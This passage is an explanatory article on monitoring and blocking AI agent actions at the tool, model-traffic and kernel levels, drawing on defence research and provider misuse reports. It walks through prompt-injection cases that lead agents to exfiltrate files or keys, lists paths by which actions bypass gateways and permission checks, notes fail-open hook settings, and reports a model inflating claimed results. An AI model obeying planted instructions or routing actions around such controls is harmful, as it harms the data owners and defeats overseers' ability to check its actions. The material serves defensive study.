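# Tool-level and LLM-level interception for AI agents: what each captures, and the case for monitoring intent

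## Where can an AI agent be intercepted between its decision and the effect?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, requesting actions through software tools and reading the results until it finishes a task or reaches a limit. Agents write and test software, configure computers, keep calendars and handle office files, often with little supervision. Many have passwords and can change things outside the conversation, so the people who run them want to be able to monitor their actions and block some of them.

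Interception means placing software between the model and the world to copy or hold back what passes. Tool-level interception happens just before a program carries out an action the model has requested. LLM-level interception (LLM stands for large language model) works on the traffic to and from the model: the prompts, the replies, the requested actions and any reasoning the model provider makes visible. Kernel-level monitoring, an older technique from computer security, works inside the operating system and follows what running programs do. These methods produce different records of the same event. Much of the dispute over how to govern agents is about whether a record of actions is enough, or whether an overseer also needs some evidence of the intent behind them.

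### One turn of the loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) traces a run in which a user asks an agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The run starts when the user's message reaches the harness, the program around the model (the paper calls it the runtime). The harness collects the agent's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, stored facts such as the user's location, and descriptions of the available tools. It combines these into a system prompt, adds the user's message, and sends both to the model.

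The model returns text that may include a chain of thought, which a reasoning model writes before it answers or acts, and a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool's name and arguments. *AttriGuard* (2026) formally defines the action at step *t* as an optional natural-language response *R*<sub>t</sub> and a set of tool calls *C*<sub>t</sub>. When *C*<sub>t</sub> is empty, the run stops until the user writes again. Because the response is optional, a model can request an action without writing any reasons for it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTARMOR*, also treat the thought as optional, and they note that some cloud providers hide it and some agents never produce it.

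Up to this point nothing has changed outside the conversation. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness extracts the tool's name and arguments from the reply and starts the matching program, which might query a database, run a shell command or contact a website. That program makes system calls, which are low-level requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a remote machine. When the program finishes, the harness adds its output to the message list and sends the list back to the model. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same division of work between model and application. It also describes an identifier for each call, which the result must include so that the two stay linked.

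So between the model's decision and its effect lie two layers of ordinary software, the harness and the operating system, and each boundary offers a place to intercept:

- LLM-level interception belongs where messages cross between the harness and the model. A gateway, a server that checks each message against a policy before passing it on, can do this in both directions.
- Tool-level interception belongs in the harness or the tool server, after the harness has extracted the tool call and before the tool's program starts.
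- Kernel-level monitoring belongs underneath the running program, at its system calls.

Pirch and colleagues compare an AI agent to an operating system. The model corresponds to an untrusted user, the tools to system calls, and the harness to the kernel, which controls who can access what. Under this comparison, a safety rule in the system prompt is not a control, because it works only through the model and later text can override it.

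Real products do not always fit these divisions. Agent Assembly's *Choosing interception layers* describes a governance toolkit with a library inside the agent's code, a proxy that decrypts outgoing web traffic, and kernel hooks. All three share a policy engine and an audit log. The proxy is hard to classify because a prompt sent to a hosted model and a stolen file sent to a stranger can both leave the machine as encrypted web requests. The same proxy could in principle do LLM-level interception on the prompt and act as a check on the file.

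### A customer file with a planted instruction

An invented case shows how the records differ. An employee of an insurance company asks an agent to summarise one customer's file. The agent has a tool for reading files and another for uploading them, which the company provides for sending finished documents to its archive. In the first turn, the model requests the file, and the harness reads it and returns the text. One page, apparently a letter from the customer, contains an instruction for AI systems to send a copy of the file to an outside address for verification before summarising it. Security researchers call such an instruction, hidden in material that the agent handles, an indirect prompt injection. In the second turn, the model writes that the file needs verification first and requests an upload to the outside address.

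If nobody intervenes, the records of that second turn look like this:

| Point | What the record contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-level | The employee's request, the file with the planted sentence, the model's remark about verification, the requested upload with its address | Whether the upload took place, until the result goes back to the model |
| Tool-level, before execution | Tool name, file path, outside address, call identifier | The employee's request, the planted sentence and the remark, unless the harness supplies them |
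| Tool-level, after execution | The same details plus the tool's output, such as a receipt from the outside server | The same context as before execution |
| Kernel-level | A process opened the customer's file, connected to an outside machine and sent data | The task, the planted sentence and the remark |

The tool-level rows describe a minimum, and some harnesses supply more. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes how an administrator of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can attach a small program, called a hook, that runs before each tool call. The hook receives the tool's name and arguments, identifiers for the call and the session, the working directory and the location of the conversation transcript. It can read the transcript to find the employee's request and the text of the file. But Claude Code writes the transcript with a delay, so the newest messages, including the remark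 about verification, may be missing when the hook has to allow or refuse the upload.

The LLM-level row also makes the optimistic assumption that the model's reason reaches the customer. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that the company's interface never returns the raw chain of thought. Customers get a summary or, by default on current models, an empty field, along with an encrypted copy that only Anthropic's servers can decrypt. The raw text is available to people who host open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how these hosts should process it, and adds that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer it for now.

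In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) staged an attack much like the invented one. They told a coding agent to download and build a software project whose instructions pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server, using a command that the attacker had disguised as a build step. Their monitor recorded both the agent's decrypted traffic with the model and the kernel events. A second language model, given the combined trace, judged the agent's actions inconsistent with its stated goal. Zheng and colleagues argue that neither record would have been adequate alone, because kernel events don't show what task the agent was given, and application-level logs miss what happens once a shell command starts other programs. This single staged attack shows that a combined record can expose an injection, but it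 can't be used to estimate how often it would.

### Recording and blocking

All of these points allow recording. Blocking also requires the action to wait for a decision on whether to allow it. For example, Anthropic's developer documentation suggests using a hook that runs before a tool call to block dangerous shell commands, and one that runs afterwards to log file changes to an audit trail.

The insurance company can block the upload at several points. Before the model reads the planted sentence, a gateway could hold back the message that carries the file to the model. The gateway could also withhold the model's reply, so the harness never receives the upload request. If the request gets through, a tool-level check can stop the upload program from starting, and a kernel-level control can block the connection. Once the data has left, a record can only help the company find out what it lost.

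Timing matters most at the kernel, where an event can finish before a defence reacts to it. Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, tested a malicious tool that checked a software patch, as its description promised, and then silently deleted a system file containing group passwords. An existing defence, AgentSentinel, watched system events and correctly flagged the deletion, but it killed the process only after the file was gone. Their own system holds each relevant system call until it has a decision on it, and in the same test it refused the deletion and let the agent finish its task. Joos and Pradel add that an attacker could exploit the delay in a design like AgentSentinel's by splitting an attack into steps that each need only one system call.

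A monitor in the right position can still fail to block. A Claude Code hook stops a tool call if it ends with exit code 2, but the call normally goes ahead if the hook ends with exit code 1, the conventional Unix signal for failure, and returns no valid decision. By default, the call also goes ahead if the hook exceeds its time limit, or never starts because someone mistyped its location, although the usual permission checks still apply. Administrators can change a setting so that a failed hook blocks the call. Without that setting, they may believe the hook will block calls when, at best, it only records them.

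The customer cannot block individual calls to some tools. Anthropic runs web searches, web fetches and code execution on its own servers when a customer enables those tools, and it usually finishes the operation before the customer's harness receives anything. The customer can record such a call or switch the tool off beforehand, but only the provider can stop the call midway.

Blocking also changes what the agent does next. Claude Code tells the model why a request was refused, and AgentBouncer adds a list of denied requests to the tool's output. Joos and Pradel expect this feedback to help an agent notice a problem and avoid it for the rest of the run. In the insurance case, the model might drop the upload and write the summary. But if the model is still trying to upload, the feedback could also help it look for another route.

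### Four meanings of intent

Writers on agent security use "intent" to mean quite different things. In AgentSight, the "Intent Stream" is all the traffic of prompts and replies. Wang and colleagues write about aligning a trace of the agent's behaviour with the *user's* intent. Anthropic advises developers to use tool calls instead of searching free text for decisions, and uses "structured intent" to mean roughly the action the model has chosen. A claim that a product monitors intent is hard to assess without knowing which of these meanings is intended.

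"Intent" can mean four things, which need separate names. The *authorised purpose* is what the user or operator asked for and permitted, which in the example is a summary and uploads to the company's archive. The *action requested* is the upload to the outside address. The *stated reason* is the model's remark that the file needs verification. The *driving goal* is whatever actually led the model to request the upload. The model might have mistaken the planted sentence for an instruction from the company, or treated verification as a routine step towards a good summary. More worryingly, training might have left it with a tendency to send data out, which the planted sentence merely triggered. Any of these could produce the same upload and the same remark.

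LLM-level interception can record the authorised purpose, the action requested and the stated reason. It captures the purpose only as far as someone wrote it into a prompt, so it misses a data-protection policy that appears only in a staff handbook. It captures the reason only if the model wrote one and the provider returned it. A tool-level record always contains the action requested, but it contains the purpose and the reason only when the harness passes them along, as it does in AgentBouncer. Kernel-level records contain none of these, but they can be used to check whether the tool did what was requested.

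No interception point captures the goal behind the model's actions, so investigators have to infer it. The model's own remark is one piece of evidence among several, and its reliability is disputed. Investigators could also rerun the second turn many times without the planted sentence. If the upload requests disappear, the sentence very probably triggered them, whatever reason the model gave. This test doesn't show what else would trigger such a request, and it requires an LLM-level record of the exact text the model received.

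Many practical decisions do not require knowing what goal is driving the agent. Uploading a customer's file to an unknown address falls outside the authorised purpose, whatever the model's reason for requesting it. The verdict in the AgentSight test was likewise based on comparing what the agent did with the goal it was supposed to serve.

### Preventing harm and explaining it

Preventing harm requires knowing, before an action takes effect, whether it should go ahead. The insurance company could stop the upload with a rule that allows customer files to go only to the archive's address. The rule needs no access to the prompt, the planted sentence or the model's remark. Joos and Pradel likewise aim to stop harmful effects, and leave the manipulation or misalignment of the model itself out of scope. The measures of success are therefore the false-negative rate, which is the share of harmful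 actions that a monitor lets through, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless ones that it flags or blocks.

Blocking an action does not explain why the agent attempted it. If the planted sentence caused the request, the company should find out who sent the letter and search its other files for similar sentences. If a loosely worded system prompt suggested that outside verification was normal, somebody should rewrite the prompt. If the model tends to send data out with little provocation, the company should stop using it. A tool-level log entry that records a refused upload to an unapproved address is consistent with all three causes. Finding the cause can wait hours or days, unlike the decision to block, but it requires a complete record because nobody knows in advance which page of which document will matter. In this case, a complete record includes a second copy of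 the customer's file.

Prevention and investigation can both use an agent's stated reason for an action. AgentBouncer uses a language model to judge system calls, and gives it the call, the user's task and the agent's rationale. The less necessary a call appears for the task, the more certain the judge must be that it is safe before allowing it. Experiments on error rates could test whether the rationale improves the judge's decisions, but they would not settle its value to an investigator. A monitor that reads only actions might stop every upload of this kind, and the company could still be unable to tell whether the letter, the prompt or the model was to blame.

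## What does tool-level interception see, and which actions bypass it?

The insurance company's tool-level rule, which lets customer files go only to the archive, works because the agent has to use the upload tool to send a file. If the agent could also run shell commands, it could send the file without calling that tool, and the rule wouldn't apply. How well a tool-level control works therefore depends on which actions pass through it and how much a tool's name and arguments reveal about those actions.

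### Gateways, permission checks and policy engines

A gateway sits between the harness and the tool servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. Many of these servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools. In an April 2026 post introducing its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, Microsoft points out that MCP has no built-in check on whether an agent may use a particular tool with particular arguments. The toolkit adds this check by comparing each call with written rules, then allowing it, refusing it or asking for approval. It also scans tool descriptions before the model reads them, because a malicious server can hide instructions there, and it inspects what the tools return.

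The harness itself checks permissions. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes deny, ask and allow rules. The harness checks them in that order and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. Denying a whole tool removes it from the model's context, while denying one kind of command leaves the tool available and blocks only the matching calls. If no rule settles an action, the harness may, depending on the mode, ask the user for approval or, in auto mode, send the action to a classifier.

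A policy engine decides on a call at dispatch, just before the harness hands it to the tool. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) converts each proposed call and its context into a fixed set of fields, such as whether the task permits this tool, whether an argument came from an untrusted source, and whether an earlier step still needs the user's approval. A deterministic program applies the rules to the fields, so the same values always produce the same verdict. Before deployment, a solver searches for any combination of values that would break a stated safety condition. But a language model fills in some of the fields, including the source of an argument, so the verdict can be wrong if the model misreads the context.

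### One call through a deterministic rule

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise customer feedback. A prompt injection leads the model to request a database query with two commands, one to read the entire table of users and one to delete the audit log. AEGIS picks the tool call out of the model's reply before the harness can run it, sends the tool's name and arguments to a checking server, and makes the agent wait.

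The server extracts all text from the arguments, however deeply nested, and flags the call as suspicious if it cannot finish. It compares the text with 22 patterns for known kinds of attack, such as a second database command attached to the first. It then applies the operator's policies and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer. The server gives more weight to the content of the arguments than to the tool's name, which makes it harder to disguise a dangerous query with a harmless name.

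A rule can reject the deletion without using information about the feedback, the injection or the model's reasons, because an agent that summarises data should not delete an audit log. The other half of the query, which reads the users table, is harder to judge because it might be proper in another task, and nothing in the query shows that this user asked only about feedback. The operator could bar the agent from that table, but that would also block legitimate requests for it.

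AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a suite that Yuan and colleagues assembled from known techniques. It also flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, a false-positive rate of 1.2%. All six were database queries containing an "or" condition, which resembles a common form of injected query. The check added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss new kinds of attack, and the suite did not test for these.

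### The case for enforcing outside the model

Microsoft argues that nobody should treat a model's instruction-following as a security boundary. In an internal test, it put safety rules only in the prompt and ran 60 cases, 45 of them adversarial. It reports a policy violation rate of 26.67% and says more than one in four adversarial scenarios succeeded, which would be 12 of the 45. The test was small and Microsoft has a product to promote, so the rate may not carry over to other agents. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact rate, because an attacker can keep rewording an injection until the model follows it, while a program that compares an address with a list gives the same answer every time.

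*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) observes that agent frameworks commonly control which tools an agent has and what form the arguments must take. Those checks don't establish that anyone authorised a particular call, especially once the model has read untrusted content. In the paper's demonstration with a simulated payment system, a real agent framework carries out an unauthorised payout. The same call fails when a separate program first checks the action and its arguments against a policy kept outside the conversation. That program also blocks a call when it cannot reach a decision.

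Such a control still needs correct configuration. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* warns that the toolkit allows every action if a developer forgets to load any policies, while the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". A strict mode avoids this by refusing anything that no rule explicitly allows. The toolkit's audit log records what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but investigators can't use it to confirm that the action succeeded.

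A rule about shell commands can also miss a program it was meant to block, because Claude Code compares the rule with the text of the command, and the same program can run from a command written differently. Anthropic therefore advises against treating a deny rule as a security boundary around a program and recommends a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a process can reach however the command is worded. Anthropic also notes that restricting the agent's web-fetching tool to approved sites doesn't cut off the rest of the internet if the agent can still use the shell.

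### Fifteen paths and eight designs

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, worked out systematically which actions each kind of control can check. They identified 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect, which fall roughly into these groups:

- **Inside the harness:** a tool whose effect stays in memory, and a direct operation on a file or network connection by the harness's own code.
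- **Other processes:** a program that a tool call starts, a background process that outlives the call, and a job handed to a scheduler or similar service.
- **Network connections:** a direct connection to another machine, and traffic through a local program that acts on it or relays it.
- **Tool servers:** calls over HTTP (the protocol of the web), calls over local pipes, calls over other local channels, calls made from inside another tool, requests that aren't tool calls, and requests from the server back to the harness.
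- **Delegation and text:** work passed to another agent, and effects that the harness produces from the model's text without a tool call.

Toyoda and colleagues compiled the list from the behaviour of real harnesses, using two AI models to propose and review candidates, so it may not be complete. They then defined eight designs, the simplest of which has no control. For each design, they derived whether an action on each path would be checked, bypass the control, or be blocked by something outside the policy, such as a network filter. They marked an outcome as conditional if it depends on how the operator connects the parts.

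The table gives their derived results for the seven designs with a control, leaving out the conditional outcomes.

| Design | Paths checked, of 15 | What the control can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | 1 | Contents and headers of the requests that pass through it |
| The same gateway, with direct network access blocked | 1, and 1 more prevented | The same |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct network access blocked | 3, and 1 more prevented | The same |
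| Harness permissions | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session context |
| Harness permissions and an HTTP gateway | 5 | Both of the above kinds of information |
| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | Argument values |
| Kernel-level control | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

A plain gateway checks only HTTP tool calls because everything else takes another route. Harness permissions also cover local tool servers, in-memory tools and programs that a tool call starts, because these all pass through the harness's dispatcher. A kernel-level control covers 13 paths unconditionally. It doesn't cover tools that work purely in memory, and it covers a job handed to a scheduler only if the job triggers a monitored event when it runs.

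Tool-level checks give more context about an action than kernel-level controls do, but they cover fewer actions. If an agent reads a file through a tool, a harness check can inspect the tool's name, the requested path and when in the session the request came. A kernel-level control can inspect the operation that opened the path and the process responsible, but it has no record of which tool call caused the operation. It also picks up activity from unrelated programs on the same machine. The entry for policy engines seems too narrow, since ActGov also uses the tool's permissions and the task's history.

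Five paths bypass every design below the kernel (that is, every design except the kernel-level one):

- direct operations by the harness's code
- traffic through a local intermediary
- jobs handed to a scheduler
- background processes
- requests from a tool server back to the harness

A permission check can approve the call that starts a background process, but it gets no new request when the process acts an hour later. Adding a gateway doesn't help, because the process doesn't go through it either.

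Toyoda and colleagues list Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files as examples of direct operations, but Anthropic documents permission rules for those tools. The harness can check the call and its file path, but it doesn't separately check the file operation that the tool then performs. For Claude Code, then, "bypassed" doesn't mean that the agent can edit any file without a permission check.

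The derived table may also understate the benefit of combining controls. It lists calls made inside another tool, and protocol requests other than tool calls, as conditional for a gateway used alone but as bypassed for a gateway combined with harness permissions. The gateway should be able to check the same traffic in both cases. Changing these entries wouldn't affect the result for the five paths, which no gateway checks.

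### What the test runs found

To test the derivations, Toyoda and colleagues ran a fixed set of 15 actions under each design. The actions covered four of the 15 paths: HTTP tool calls, tool calls over local pipes, direct operations by the harness's code, and direct network connections. The researchers replayed the actions without a language model so that every run attempted the same ones.

To avoid relying on a control's own log, the tests used a separate sensor, Tracee, to record events in the kernel. Software then compared that record with the control's decisions. An action that appeared in the kernel record without a matching decision counted as a bypass. A refusal counted only if the kernel record confirmed that the action had not happened. Before each measurement, the control had to refuse a forbidden action to show that it had finished starting up. Otherwise, actions it missed during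 startup would have looked like bypasses.

On its own, the gateway from Microsoft's toolkit applied its policy only to the HTTP tool calls. Blocking direct network access stopped two more actions, and routing local tool servers through the gateway extended its policy to their calls. Harness permissions and the in-process policy engine each covered both HTTP and local tool calls.

Harness permissions and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls in the test set. The other eight actions, which were direct network connections, process starts, file writes and access to credentials, took effect unchecked in every run. The unchecked process starts don't contradict the derived result that harness permissions check programs started by a tool call, because the set didn't test that case.

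For the kernel position, the researchers used *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It checked seven actions, allowing six and killing one newly started process. It missed all seven tool calls and one direct network action, which fell into a documented gap in its coverage. The derived figure of 13 paths is therefore an upper limit on what a kernel control could check. Actual coverage depends on which events the developers chose to monitor.

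In these runs, ActPlane, the kernel-level control, checked seven of the eight actions that the combined harness and gateway missed, and the harness and gateway checked all the tool calls that ActPlane missed. Using all three together might have left only one of the 15 actions unchecked. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining layers this way but did not run that combination. ActPlane also failed to load on two of the three kernel versions they tried, so installing it may take some work.

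The runs leave 11 paths untested, including all the conditional outcomes. They also measure only whether an action reached a control, so a harmful action that a badly written policy approves still counts as "checked" and adds to coverage. Toyoda and colleagues did not test the controls against an attacker, and they caution that ActPlane's single refusal doesn't establish how well it enforces a policy.

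Their survey of existing products suggests that the narrower designs are also the most common. Gateways were the largest group, and ActPlane was the only kernel-level system they found to test. However, many of the classifications are based on documentation, and a product's coverage can vary with how a customer deploys it.

### Kernel-level monitoring on its own

ActPlane performed better in its developers' own tests, which focused on actions that bypass the tool layer. Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from the instruction files of real software projects and built 190 recorded runs around them. In 114 of these runs a rule was broken, either directly through a tool call or through a script or auxiliary file that appeared harmless. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, compared with 34–40% for three tool-level controls. ActPlane and the tool-level controls performed about equally on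 direct violations, but the tool-level controls found almost nothing when the harmful effect was hidden inside another program.

This is consistent with guardscope's finding that ActPlane missed every tool call, because Zheng and colleagues tested rules about commands, files and connections, which ActPlane monitors, while Toyoda and colleagues also included calls to tool servers. ActPlane also wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 harmless runs, mostly because the rules were too broad. The three tool-level controls did so in 24 to 28 of them.

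A second test used 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks, each of which tempted the agent to act unsafely. With no safeguard in place, the agent did so in 106 tasks, and ActPlane stopped it in 78 of them. In the other 28, the harm was in a chat message, the contents of a file, or a change inside a remote service, none of which ActPlane monitors. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it.

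In both tests, the kernel-level rules depended on information from outside the kernel. A language model read the project's instructions or the task description and translated them into rules about specific commands and files. The study of instruction files suggests that writing such rules usually requires more than the instructions themselves. Zheng and colleagues examined 64 software projects and found 1,127 policies that a computer could in principle check from file contents or system events. Only 26.4% of these specified everything needed to write a rule. Another 64.2% required knowledge of the project, such as which command runs the full set of tests. The remaining 9.4% depended on the current task, such as whether the user had approved an update.

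A kernel-level refusal also does little to help the agent correct itself. When ActPlane returned only a generic refusal, the agent complied with the rule after 31.4% of detections. When ActPlane explained which rule applied and what to do instead, the figure rose to 97.7%. Kernel-level monitoring alone can stop a prohibited operation, but someone must still explain the prohibition for the agent to finish the job properly.

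### Identical calls with different purposes

Even when every action reaches a control, two identical calls can differ in whether anyone authorised them. Suppose the letter in the insurance case had told the agent to upload the customer's file to the company's own archive. If an employee had asked for the same upload, the tool, file and address would all match, so the archive rule would permit both calls. The control could identify the unauthorised call only by checking what the employee had asked for.

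Tracking where an argument came from helps with some of these cases. Zhang and colleagues note that a value can be harmless when the user supplies it and malicious when the agent takes it from an untrusted email. But a value from a trustworthy source can still be used in an action the user didn't authorize. For example, an address in the company's staff directory may be genuine even though the employee never asked the agent to send anything there.

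*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) tested this distinction with 50 attacks that used trusted but unauthorised arguments. A control that checked only the source of each argument allowed all 50. The paper's system, IntentFlow, also compared the arguments with an "intent contract" and blocked all 50. A stricter control modelled on CaMeL, an existing defence that derives permitted actions and data flows from the user's request, also stopped every attack but rejected 16 of 50 harmless tasks. In a test with a live model, the model proposed 17 corrupted calls across 110 attacks, and IntentFlow blocked all 17.

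In this contract, "intent" means the authorised purpose. IntentFlow can detect an argument that falls outside that purpose without establishing why the model chose it. These results therefore support giving a tool-level control access to the user's request, but they don't show that it also needs the model's reasoning.

Context supplied once can also go out of date. Joos and Pradel's AgentBouncer stores its judging model's verdict on each system call for the rest of the run and reuses it when the agent requests the same access again. The judging model can also extend an approval to everything below a chosen folder. This saves repeated judgments, but an access that was necessary at one step may later serve a different purpose, and the stored approval would still apply.

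### Harmful sequences of permitted steps

A sequence of tool calls can do harm even when each call is permitted. In Microsoft's example, a policy lets an agent read a database and send chat messages, so the agent could read the customer list and post it in a public channel without breaking the policy. The toolkit currently judges each call separately. For now, Microsoft suggests limiting the number of calls and searching their arguments for personal data. It plans to add rules for whole workflows and a step in which agents declare their plans in advance.

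A control can catch some sequences by keeping a record of earlier actions. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a tracker that raises the risk rating when an agent's actions match, in order, one of seven predefined attack patterns. In one pattern, the agent reads a credentials file, encodes the contents and sends them to another machine. Yang reports that the whole system gave the correct verdict in 96.7% of 630 test scenarios, but Yang had already revised the rules and doesn't present the result as a test on unseen cases. This kind of tracker also catches only sequences that someone has anticipated.

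*Agenra* (2026) instead tracks what the task has already used. Its rules come from a contract that the application checks against the user's request, and tool outputs cannot rewrite them. Each call uses up an approval or part of a quota before the tool runs, so an agent can't reuse one approval indefinitely. The system can prove that an approval existed and that the call used it, but it doesn't check the reviewer's judgment.

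The purpose of some steps is unclear until a later step reveals it. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that follows an online guide to set up a software project. The guide tells it to install a small script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so blocking them all would disrupt ordinary work. This one later tries to send the user's private key to an attacker.

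Kairos runs the agent inside a virtual machine, where all its file and network operations cross a monitored boundary, whether they come from a tool call or from a script that the agent wrote. Written rules settle most of these operations. When the rules can't settle a file change, Kairos postpones the decision, applies the change to a temporary copy, and lets the agent continue. A language model or a person later reviews the sequence of operations alongside the user's task and decides whether to make the change permanent. In the example, the rules block the attempt to send the key, and the reviewer then discards the script.

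Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo, a benchmark that places prompt injections in the material an agent reads. Kairos reduced the success rate of attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, compared with 82.7% without any defence. A strict version that refused everything the written rules didn't allow was about equally secure, but the agent completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks. On this benchmark, the extra context did little to stop more attacks and mainly helped by letting legitimate work through.

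Kairos can delay a file change, or a message for which the agent needs only a confirmation. But if the agent needs another machine's actual reply before it can continue, the reviewer has to decide before the request is sent, without seeing the later steps that might explain it. The reviewer also reads material that an attacker may have written, so a prompt injection can target the reviewer as well as the agent.

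## What does LLM-level interception see, and what does it leave out?

If the model in the insurance case had read the planted instruction and refused to follow it, it would not have requested an upload. A tool-level log would contain nothing unusual, so the company would not learn from it that someone had tried to steal a customer's file. The evidence would be in the traffic between the harness and the model, which includes the letter, the employee's request and the refusal. Usually, the company that deploys the agent can intercept this traffic by routing it through a proxy, and the provider receives it anyway because the model runs on the provider's servers.

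### A proxy that edits the model's replies

The simplest proxy only logs. The harness sends its requests to the proxy's address, and the proxy forwards them to the model, keeps a copy of each prompt and reply, and passes the reply back unchanged. This adds little delay and can't block legitimate work by mistake, but the harness can still act on a harmful reply. To prevent that, a proxy has to hold the reply until it has the whole tool call, judge the call, and change the reply if necessary.

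Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, describe a proxy of this second kind, the Safety Router. It is part of AgentWarden, a system for limiting which tools an agent can use. The router sits between OpenClaw, an open-source harness for personal agents, and Ollama, a program that runs language models. It forwards each request to Ollama and searches the model's reply for tool calls, which then go through up to two checks:

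1. Fixed rules, which take about 0.1 milliseconds, block every call to the tools that run shell commands or start further agents. They also look for dangerous arguments, such as the location of login keys, and for phrases typical of prompt injection.
2. If the rules find nothing, a small language model classifies the call, which takes about 800 milliseconds. Sidik and Rokach trained it on 273 labelled examples. The router skips this check for tools it treats as safe, such as file reading and web search.

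The router deletes a blocked call from the reply and inserts a message telling the agent that the operation is not permitted. OpenClaw never receives the call, so it can neither run nor log it. When Sidik and Rokach recorded what reached the harness in one of their tests, the list of tool calls was empty in these cases. The firm can then find the attempt only in the router's own database.

The main test gave the agent 400 harmless and 100 adversarial tasks, and the router blocked 26.2% of the 447 tool calls it intercepted. It stopped all 70 shell commands, but only because it bans the shell tool, so this doesn't show that it can tell a harmful command from a harmless one. It also blocked about 22 harmless attempts to write files, which Sidik and Rokach attribute to training data made up almost entirely of calls to block. Of the 100 adversarial tasks, the router stopped 38 and the model refused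 54. In the other eight, the model requested nothing dangerous.

AgentWarden did much worse on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark that Hempel and colleagues also used to test Kairos. Over 949 attack cases, it reduced the attackers' success rate only from 90.3% to 88.9%. Sidik and Rokach explain that these attacks arrive in tool outputs, whereas their system governs tool calls. That explanation seems incomplete, because an injection on this benchmark usually succeeds by getting the agent to call a tool, such as one that transfers money. The calls probably got through because they were ordinary uses of permitted tools. Because the router works at the LLM level, it forwarded both the user's request and the planted text, and a monitor could have compared these with the call. But this router was built mainly to check the call itself.

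The router can also miss a tool call in a format it doesn't recognise. One model in the tests wrote its calls as marked-up text inside an ordinary reply, and the system needed a separate parser to find them. Harmful answers that contain no tool call pass through. In one live test, a user asked how to give a remote person control of a computer, and the model wrote the instructions as plain text. Sidik and Rokach have since added an optional filter for such text. It correctly sorted four dangerous and three harmless samples, but it is off by default because it slows replies. Gemma 4, another model they tested, returns its chain of thought in a separate field, which AgentWarden does not yet inspect.

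### Refusals and abandoned plans

The 54 tasks that the model refused would have left no trace in a tool-level log. A firm with a copy of the model's traffic could find out what the agent had been asked to do and where the request came from, then look for the same text in other files. This matters most when the model is good at refusing, because a tool-level log may then show no sign of a steady series of attacks.

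A copy of the traffic can also preserve plans that the agent never carried out. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group, GTG-20006, that used Claude to automate much of its work. Investigators identified more than 20 organisations in the group's planning, reconnaissance and live operations. If an organisation appeared only in the planning, its own logs would have shown nothing, but the investigators could still learn that it was a target. However, a plan in a transcript doesn't prove that anyone attempted it.

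### Monitoring by the model's provider

When an agent's user is the attacker, the model provider may be the only party able to monitor the agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group built an attack framework around Claude Code and used it against roughly 30 organisations, breaking into a handful of them. The framework ran its tools on systems the attackers controlled, so Anthropic couldn't put a permission check in front of those tools, but it did have the traffic to and from Claude.

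In that traffic, the attackers falsely claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be testing defences. They also divided the operation into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own. A monitor that judged one request at a time, using the purpose given in the prompt, could therefore have approved every request in the campaign.

Anthropic says "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". It doesn't identify the record that raised the first alarm, but it describes the evidence it used afterwards. Investigators analysed the timing, volume and pattern of requests, and concluded that Claude had done 80–90% of the tactical work without human direction. At its peak, the attack made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than people can type. The investigators also found a large disparity between the data going into the model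 and the text coming out, and took this as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen data rather than writing explanations for a human reader.

This case supports monitoring at the LLM level more strongly than it supports reading the model's reasoning. The evidence Anthropic describes is mostly about patterns across many requests, and its account doesn't mention the chain of thought. Someone could have found part of this pattern by counting and timing the requests, without reading their contents.

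The case also shows why a transcript is poor evidence of damage. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery. An investigator who believed every claim would overestimate what the attackers had achieved. Anthropic adds that it can see only how Claude was used, so it would not see any work the group did with other models.

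Provider-side monitoring now operates on a larger scale. In a later analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had found through automated safeguards and investigations and banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It has since updated its classifiers and expanded what it calls probe detections. In AI research, a probe is usually a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, which an outside proxy never receives.

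A provider may also have records of traffic that the account's owner lacks. In another case in the 2026 report, attackers stole a company's keys for an AI service and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A proxy on the company's network would probably have recorded none of this, because the attackers could connect to the service from elsewhere. The provider's records would have included the traffic, but listed it under the company's account even though the company had not sent it.

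### What happens after the request

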